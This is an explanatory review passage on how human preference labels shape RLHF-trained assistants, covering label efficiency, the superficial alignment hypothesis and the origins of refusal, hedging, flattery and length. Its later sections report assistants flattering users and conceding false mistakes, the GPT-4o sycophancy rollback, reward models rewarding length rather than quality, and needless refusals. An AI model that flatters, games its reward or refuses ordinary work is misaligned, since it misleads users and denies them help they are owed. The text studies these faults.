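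Ranking accuracy therefore doesn't measure all of the damage, because reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, and reversed labels shrink them. Reversing 30% of the labels looks harmless in an accuracy test, but it could weaken the assistant's training unless the developer adjusts the KL penalty to compensate.

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on equal numbers of different types of answer pair. Choosing pairs of very different answers, which they had expected to be more informative than similar ones, often helped the smallest model but made little difference to those with a billion weights or more, compared with choosing pairs at random. Two answers can differ greatly in wording even when the choice between them adds no new information for training the reward model.

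### Choosing which answers to compare

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had more success by choosing pairs according to what the reward model had not yet learned. They trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion weights, on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, itself trained on real human feedback, chose between answers in place of human labellers. It used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn its scores for two answers into a probability, and picked one at random according to that probability.

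The researchers compared four ways of using these labels:

| Method | Source of the answers | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Once, after collecting all the labels |
| Periodic | The most recent assistant | From scratch, after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | The current assistant, with pairs picked at random | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The current assistant, with pairs picked for their information | After every 64 labels |

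Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some training. In this method, the update for each answer depends on its estimated probability of winning minus one half, so answers that are likely to lose become less probable. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to that difference each time, which makes the assistant slightly more likely to repeat any answer it trains on.

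One method chooses informative pairs using 100 small networks attached to the reward model. Each network starts with different random weights and learns from the same labels. For every prompt, the assistant writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs, and each network estimates the probability that one answer in a pair would be preferred to the other. The method then selects the pair with the most varied estimates for labelling.

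In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The networks' predictions differed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They differed most on "positive" and "Neutral", where a label would show which reading of the comment people preferred.

This also avoids wasting labels on pairs that people cannot rank. If all 100 networks estimate a probability of 50%, the variation is zero, and the method selects another pair. It selects pairs for which the networks' predictions conflict, which is close to the even split of candidates assumed in the one-in-a-million example.

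The researchers measured each method by how often the simulator preferred the trained assistant's answers to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the offline method's result with 200,000. Choosing better pairs explains only part of this tenfold reduction in labels, because online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training.

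The report's most striking claim is that a million labels used this way would be worth a billion used offline, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the following curve to the results of each method, where w is the share of comparisons the assistant wins, n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants:

w = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

A billion labels is 5,000 times the number of training prompts. The prediction is also very sensitive to b. The gain grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If b were 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

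The tenfold reduction in labels was measured, but the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the assistants. If it has quirks that people don't share, a more efficient method will also learn those quirks sooner and score higher for it. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results should carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the models being trained, so its preferences are more complex than anything those models produce. That complexity makes the preferences hard to learn, but it doesn't show that they match people's preferences.

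Real labellers would also have to work differently under this method. Training on 200,000 prompts in batches of 64 means updating the models 3,125 times, and each update has to wait for people to judge the latest answers. Anthropic and Meta instead collected comparisons for about a week at a time.

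## How much of the assistant was already in the base model?

A good prompt alone made GPT-3 a much better assistant. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt. Researchers have since made passable assistants from newer base models using a thousand demonstrations, a 671-word prompt, or three hand-written rules.

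### GPT-3 with a good prompt

Two of the InstructGPT researchers competed to find the prompt. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and wrote two candidates containing worked examples. The winning prompt was the one whose answers scored highest on the reward model. That model was trained on human labels, so the labels contributed a little even here, but choosing one of four candidates takes only two bits of information.

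Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers rated InstructGPT highest, followed by the model trained on demonstrations, then prompted GPT-3, with plain GPT-3 lowest. Prompting GPT-3 worked about as well as training it on a million examples from either of two public collections of language tasks.

The share of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 that the prompt accounts for depends on the scale. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against GPT-3 without the prompt and 71% against GPT-3 with it. Its lead over an even split therefore fell from 35 points to 21, so the prompt seems to account for 14 of the 35 points, or 40%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two win rates correspond to score gaps of 1.73 and 0.90, so the prompt closes 48% of the gap. With margins of error of three points on the first win rate and four on the second, that 48% could be anywhere from 28% to 64%.

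The win rates don't fit neatly on one scale either. InstructGPT beat the model trained on demonstrations 73.4% of the time, slightly more often than it beat prompted GPT-3, even though labellers rated the demonstration-trained model higher than prompted GPT-3. The difference between the two win rates is within the margin of error, but it shows that conclusions drawn from subtracting win rates are unreliable.

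Giving the share of the assistant's behaviour that was already in the base model would be misleading even with exact figures, because prompting and training have some of the same effects. Either can stop GPT-3 from answering a question with more questions. Training adds less if the model has already been prompted, and a prompt may add almost nothing if the model has already been trained, so the share credited to each depends on which comes first.

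Win rates also measure only which answers people prefer. Labellers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given a prompt to help it follow instructions. The smaller model almost certainly knew less, so the labellers must have rewarded something other than knowledge.

### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for this later training.

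To test this, the researchers trained LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 demonstrations, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Of the demonstrations, 400 came from StackExchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a single style, so they removed, for example, StackExchange answers written in the first person.

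LIMA used human judgements of quality, though it did not use comparisons. Its StackExchange answers had to be the top answer to their question, with a score of at least 10 from the site's voters.

The answers in LIMA's thousand demonstrations averaged about 685 tokens, so together they contain more text than InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations. At 2 bits per token, they carry about 1.4 million bits, well above the most that InstructGPT's rankings could carry. LIMA is therefore stronger evidence that a few examples can be enough than that a small amount of information can be.

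Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of preference data. A fair test would have trained LLaMA on the same demonstrations with and without RLHF.

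Adding more examples of the same kind did not help. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight LLaMA on up to 16 times as many StackExchange examples, ChatGPT's grades for the answers stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied prompts also helped. A few examples of something missing from the data could make a large difference. The first version of LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 sample conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46.

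Safety was harder to get from so few examples. The training set included 13 harmful or otherwise problematic requests, with answers that refused at least partly and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It tended to miss intentions the user did not state openly. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

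### Style saturates before mathematics

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) object that LIMA's evaluation mostly measured style. They trained Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of demonstrations, up to 10,000, and tested them on mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of demonstrations.

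They also asked GPT-4o to classify the models' mistakes. After 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the answer format. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew, and this accounted for most of the later improvement.

Their most informative experiment trained one version of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 of LIMA's demonstrations and another on 1,000 worked school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new mathematics problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version in 0.24%. A judge that can favour conversational but wrong answers this strongly is a poor guide to a model's ability, and some of the support for the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from judges of this kind.

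Low accuracy after training on LIMA's demonstrations does not prove that Llama-3-8B lacked the ability to do mathematics, because LIMA's data contain few examples of how to work through a problem. A single score is not enough to tell whether the mathematics examples taught the model new reasoning or showed it when to use reasoning it had already learned.

### Which words does tuning change?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied the effect of tuning by comparing an assistant with its base model token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer a question, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model, Llama-2-7b, the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had chosen.

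Across 1,000 questions, the assistant's token was also the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time. In three pairs of base and tuned models, only about 5% to 7% of tokens were "shifted", meaning they fell outside the base model's top three. Two of the tuned models had learned from demonstrations alone, and the one trained with RLHF had a similar share of shifted tokens.

Most of the shifted tokens were words related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that carried facts were usually the same in both models. For example, when the assistant named the smallest dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first at that point. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

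The comparison understates the effect of tuning because the base model is always given the assistant's previous words. If it generated the whole answer itself, it would soon write something else. If it matched the assistant 77.7% of the time at each of 100 positions, independently, it would produce the same answer about once in 90 billion attempts. Early tokens also affect later ones. An answer that starts with "I cannot" continues very differently from one that starts with "Sure", even if the base model would have continued both in the same way as the assistant.

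Lambert argues in *Beyond “Just Style”* that style should not be treated as a minor matter, because it is bound up with information and is valuable in its own right. A retelling of a familiar story, for example, can become a bestseller. He compares two versions of the open model Tülu 3, one trained on demonstrations and one also trained on preferences. Both give similar information when asked what RLHF is, but the second version's answer is longer and adds numbered lists and headings.

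Lambert adds that well-executed RLHF raises scores on popular tests. His example, Llama 3, did very well with Arena's voters, apparently because its answers were more succinct and clever than its rivals'. That is evidence that people value the style, but Arena's votes also measure preferences, so they can't establish that RLHF improved other abilities. Lambert acknowledges that RLHF can damage those abilities. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that preference training improved human ratings of its models but lowered their benchmark scores.

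Lambert still thinks that a good deal of the assistant comes from the base model. According to a summary by Manning, which publishes the printed edition of his textbook, he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis misleading in the first chapter and favours an "elicitation" view, in which later training draws out and strengthens useful behaviour latent in the base model. He compares this to a Formula 1 team that keeps the same chassis all season but makes the car much faster. On this view, the base model can supply most of the ability while tuning still takes a lot of work.

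### An assistant made from a prompt

If tuning mainly changes a few stylistic tokens, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a prompting method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with example answers. It has 1,011 tokens, or about 2,000 bits at 2 bits per token.

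GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The average scores were:

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version | How the developer tuned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 | Demonstrations and RLHF |
| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 | Demonstrations |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 | Demonstrations and RLHF |

The prompt did better than tuning for the two stronger base models and worse for the weakest. The safety scores are the most surprising. Llama-2-70b scored 1.50 for safety with only a template marking the question and answer, but 4.88 with the description of the assistant and a single example, about renewable energy. The example had nothing to do with refusing, so the model must have been able to act on the description. Llama-2-7b needed more examples, scoring 4.29 with three and 4.97 with eight.

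These results do not show that Meta's 1.4 million comparisons contributed only 2,000 bits of information, because the prompt gave the base model some of what had already been learned about people's preferences through RLHF. Lin and colleagues adapted the prompt's description from the system prompt, or standing instructions, that Meta recommended for Llama-2-chat. They modelled its examples on ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose answers people found better organised, more engaging and more polite. The GPT-based judges may also favour answers that resemble ChatGPT's, although people comparing pairs of answers agreed with their verdicts 87.8% of the time.

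URIAL's scores also apply only to the kinds of task in the test. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and assistants that carry out multi-step tasks.

### Following instructions without training on them

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on LIMA's answers with the questions deleted, so the training data didn't show which answer belonged to which question. They also trained models on single tasks, such as writing poems from titles, and then gave them ordinary requests.

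A language model judged each result against the same base model trained on LIMA's questions and answers together, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good:

| Training | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without the questions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
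| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The first experiment suggests that the base models could already match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this directly by giving Llama-2-7B an instruction and two good answers, one to that instruction and one to another. The base model gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after LIMA training. However, it gave other text, such as a further question, a higher probability than either answer.

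The single-task results are harder to explain. After training only on poems, Llama-2-7B answered in ordinary prose when asked how American states got their names. The model trained on chess was the exception and replied to almost everything with a chess game.

Hewitt and colleagues suspected that very simple changes separate a base model from one that follows instructions. They wrote three rules and multiplied the base model's token probabilities by those the rules produced. One makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, another discourages repeated tokens, and the third raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. With these rules, untuned Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the time, about as often as the best single-task model. Dropping any one rule cut this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

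The rules would fit into a few hundred bits, so they are the closest thing in the literature to the one-bit switch imagined earlier. But they produce a poor assistant. It loses three quarters of its comparisons with a 7-billion-weight model trained on about 1,000 examples, and Hewitt and colleagues say only one of the three sample answers they print is really good.

### Assistants in the pre-training data

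A base model's behaviour may already reflect human feedback before any tuning. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted its answers widely on the web, and a base model trained on them can learn to imitate an assistant that human labels helped shape. Some developers also deliberately include instructions and answers in pre-training data, a practice Hewitt and colleagues describe as increasingly common.

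GPT-3 avoids this problem because it dates from 2020, before InstructGPT existed. The prompt's results with GPT-3 must have come from text that people wrote for other reasons, together with the worked examples. The case is less clear for newer models such as Llama-3-8B, which Raghavendra and colleagues used, because its pre-training text runs to March 2023.

Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B partly to check whether instruction data in pre-training explained their results. OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any, whereas Meta had given no such assurance about Llama 2. The two models behaved very similarly, so deliberate instruction data can't be the whole explanation. The word "assistant" in the format wasn't acting as a hidden prompt either. When the researchers replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B", the win rate for Llama-2-7B trained on answers alone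 fell only from 43.3% to 41.8%.

OLMo-7B's training data may still have included stray conversations with chatbots. One of the three rules is weak evidence of a similar influence on Llama 2. This rule lowers the probabilities of "I", "We" and "should", because the researchers found that base models used these words to refuse ordinary requests. Needless refusals are a well-known fault of RLHF-trained assistants, though people on the web also turn requests down. None of these experiments measures how much of a newer base model's helpfulness comes from earlier assistants, so the later results give an upper estimate of what a model can learn from ordinary human text.

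### Measuring what is missing, in bits

People disagree about the superficial alignment hypothesis partly because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these terms with task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help.

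Solving 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably take a very long program, because it would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. A good base model can already do most of that work. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they could reach at each program length, without defining "short".

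They wrote the programs in Python, without counting the code of standard libraries, and used three methods:

- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt, unpacks it and puts it before every question.
- **Training data.** The program stores compressed examples and trains the model on them when it runs.
- **Extra weights.** The program stores a small set of additional weights and attaches them to the model.

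The base model compresses the text, so text that it predicts well takes very few bits. The best short programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones used training data, and the best long ones used extra weights.

The researchers tested three open base models on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, a test of instruction following. The base models alone solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of them. The program is about as much data as 90 words of plain text, and far less than even Anthropic's labels carried after allowing for disagreement.

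Raising Olmo3-32B's score further, to 78.4%, took about 1.2 million bits, or 275 times as many, and the longest programs improved little on that. This partly reconciles Zhou and Raghavendra. A base model can reach a good score with few bits but need many more to reach its best one, so scores can keep rising with more data even if most of the ability was there from the start.

Measuring program length also shows why the size of a change to the weights is misleading. Other researchers had compressed fine-tuning changes to about one bit per weight, or 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study. All the mathematics training data takes only about 30 million bits, so a program that stores the data and repeats the training can be 100 times shorter.

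Pre-training was still essential. The best program for Olmo3-7B solved 67.6% of the mathematics problems when starting from the pretrained weights, but only 1.1% when starting from random weights. After the developers tuned the models, much shorter programs were enough to reach good scores. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, but for the tuned models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores little. The developers' tuning had included training data for both mathematics and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect.

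### The instruction-following result and the labels

IFEval seems closest to an assistant's work, and it needed the longest programs relative to the labels. All three base models reached their best scores with programs of slightly over 10 million bits, and a later pre-training checkpoint of Olmo3-7B needed about 25 million. Llama 2's comparisons and strength ratings, the largest of the label totals, could carry 4.3 million bits, less than half the lower figure. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the labels could not have supplied what a base model lacks.

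But the 10 million bits are only an upper bound. No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so one much shorter than 10 million bits may exist. The figure also covers everything the program stores, including questions and answers, whereas the label totals include only the choices.

InstructGPT can be measured in roughly the same way. A program that rebuilt it from GPT-3 would need about 1.1 million bits for the demonstrations, by the earlier estimate, about 13 million for the ranked prompts, and at most 613,000 for the rankings. It would not need to store the answers that labellers ranked, because the models could regenerate them from a saved random seed. Without the prompts for reinforcement learning, the total would be nearly 15 million bits, which is similar to the IFEval figure, and human rankings would make up at most about 4% of it.

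IFEval is also a narrow test of an assistant. It uses instructions that code can check, such as writing at least a certain number of words or avoiding commas. The best program for Olmo3-7B still passed 26.6% of the time when starting from random weights, presumably because some of these constraints are easy to meet by accident. IFEval doesn't measure whether an assistant flatters its users or corrects them, or whether it would refuse to help with a burglary.

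## Which behaviours can be traced to human feedback?

Refusing harmful requests has the clearest link to human feedback, because Anthropic trained assistants both with and without the labels meant to teach it. The best evidence comes from training the same base model on different labels or, failing that, testing one model before and after preference training. The evidence on flattery, length and word choice is weaker because, in most of those studies, something besides the labels also changed or language models replaced human judges.

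Comparing two companies' finished assistants reveals little about which behaviours came from human feedback, because their base models, demonstrations and guidelines differ too. Finding that labellers preferred a trait helps narrow down which traits the labels could have encouraged, but it doesn't show that the feedback caused the trait. The base model may already have had it, or the reward model may have failed to learn the preference.

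### How researchers read preference data

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to compress a preference dataset into written principles. Language models then apply the principles to test how well these explain the choices in the dataset. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues first look for patterns in the answers, then describe them in words.

The researchers convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their content and style, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference using about four features from a list of 32. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. The researchers discard descriptions that don't fit new pairs, then estimate how much each remaining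 feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

Some of the effects they found in five datasets are large:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
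| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |

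As a check, Movva and colleagues compared the features with reasons that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. At least one of the features active for a pair of responses matched the written reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The links between features and preferences are still correlations, so a feature may only occur alongside whatever the annotators cared about. The researchers also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, so the results provide little evidence about how much people value accuracy.

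*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model to find what the model learned from the preference labels. One feature that raises the score responds to text offering guidance and encouragement, and another responds to mathematical reasoning.

### Refusal

Bai and colleagues trained some of Anthropic's assistants on helpfulness labels alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Crowdworkers found the helpful-only assistants far easier to push into harmful behaviour. Those trained on both were also very helpful but much less harmful. Anthropic had sought to make them less harmful by giving workers the red-teaming task.

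The harmlessness labels came with their own conversations, so the two kinds of assistant differed in the conversations they were trained on as well as in people's judgements. Some of the gap may come simply from including harmful requests in the training data. These conversations also tended to get worse as they went on, because each continued from the reply that the worker had marked as more harmful. Bai and colleagues thought this was a good way to explore bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. It may have contributed to the evasiveness that Anthropic had never asked for and later tried to remove.

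Arena's voters had the opposite preference. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found in that dataset. In the pairs they examined where refusal was a strong feature, the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe content.

They then tested the effect of changing only the labels. A reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on Arena's votes picked the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard test, where guessing would have scored 25%. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. A small set of votes had therefore taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers, although the researchers did not train an assistant with it.

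### Hedging

InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, saying there was no single answer when one was fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knew. If they were right, the hedging was an excess of a trait OpenAI had asked for. Confirming this would require a second set of labels from people who had not received that instruction.

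Anthropic's workers, who had more freedom to decide what counted as helpful, preferred confident answers. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, and giving advice without first asking a clarifying question raised it by 7. Movva and colleagues connect this to earlier research finding that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. Consistent with this, Anthropic's reward model scored a fluent but false account of American elections above an admission of ignorance.

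The contrast supports OpenAI's suspicion, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts, labellers and models. Many of the uncertain answers in HH-RLHF may have been unhelpful. If the workers were marking down answers that evaded questions the model could have answered, their choices were reasonable, but a reward model could still learn the broader and worse rule that any admission of uncertainty is bad.

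### Flattery

Assistants trained on human feedback flatter users, although no developer asked labellers to reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All tended to praise an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

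To see whether labels could explain this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model using these features predicted the workers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

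Sharma and colleagues also measured flattery during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, whose reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. During this training, the assistant became more likely to adjust its praise to the user's taste and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. However, repeating the user's mistake became less common when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers from an older model. Some flattery was already present before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training or demonstrations must have contributed.

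Another test used prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the persuasive answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so the persuasive answers must have convinced them rather than pleased them. Asking labellers to avoid flattery would not prevent this mistake.

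Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, dispute the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery, and had a language model grade both the user's claims and the answers. For each dataset, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one:

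| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement with the user was stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral question. Among Arena's voters, this pattern was strongly reversed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences partly to who was judging and what the developers had asked them to do.

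A weak preference in the labels can still have a large effect on an assistant. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(35.5/24.9), or 0.35, if the answers differ in nothing else. If an assistant starts out giving each kind of answer half the time, ideal training would raise the share of agreeable answers to 67% with β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, at 0.5, and to 97% with β at 0.1. Real answers differ in many ways at once, but how much an assistant flatters still depends on β as well as on the size of the preference in the data.

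Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured two other possible causes. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against an AI judge whose written criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, but randomly chosen values changed the model's behaviour in both directions. Adding a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models without any further training.

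### The GPT-4o withdrawal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

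OpenAI blamed those ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

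This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company published no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs-up reward. The episode still shows that different kinds of feedback can favour different behaviour. A labeller compares two answers under written guidelines, whereas a ChatGPT user rates one answer to a question they care about, without guidelines. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called training on thumbs-up data risky in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

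Human feedback also failed as a safeguard. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went by the users' reaction. People had rewarded flattery even though OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it.

### Length

Assistants tend to write longer answers after RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward-model scores came from length alone. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. Only WebGPT used labels from hired human judges. The StackExchange dataset used votes from the site. For RLCD, a language model wrote two answers to each prompt, one when told to be helpful and one when told to be unhelpful.

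The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each band before and after reinforcement learning. If the assistant had only learned to write more, its answers would score no better than earlier ones of the same length. They also trained assistants with no reward model at all, using a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning:

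| Dataset | Average tokens before and after | Share of score gain at equal length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| StackExchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share at equal length was 15%. For the win rates, OpenAI's language models judged the answers in place of people, and these models may favour long answers.

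Even so, length can't fully explain the last column. On WebGPT's questions, the assistant trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training for length apparently improved the answers in some other way, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the assistant add description instead of repeating itself.

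The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favoured them much more strongly. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, out of a maximum of 1. When the researchers balanced the training pairs so that longer answers had no overall advantage, the correlation disappeared, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It seems to have learned little from the labels except to score longer answers higher.

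Labellers had reason to prefer longer answers, which can contain more useful information. Layout may also explain part of the effect. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate on Arena by 19 points when length was held constant. In Community Alignment, most annotators disliked paragraphs where an answer could have used bullet points, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. If Llama 3's success with Arena's voters did come from being succinct, preference training does not always favour long answers.

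### Opinions

An assistant may adopt its user's opinions or have consistent leanings of its own. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested whether models trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone adopted users' opinions. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, users introduced themselves as holding certain views on politics, philosophy or language-technology research, and the models' multiple-choice answers tended to match. This form of flattery can make the same assistant lean left or right depending on the user.

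Bai and colleagues measured bias in their models before and after RLHF. Training made the models' language about every racial and religious group more positive, but the differences between groups remained. This would be expected if workers preferred a friendly tone and seldom saw answers about two groups side by side.

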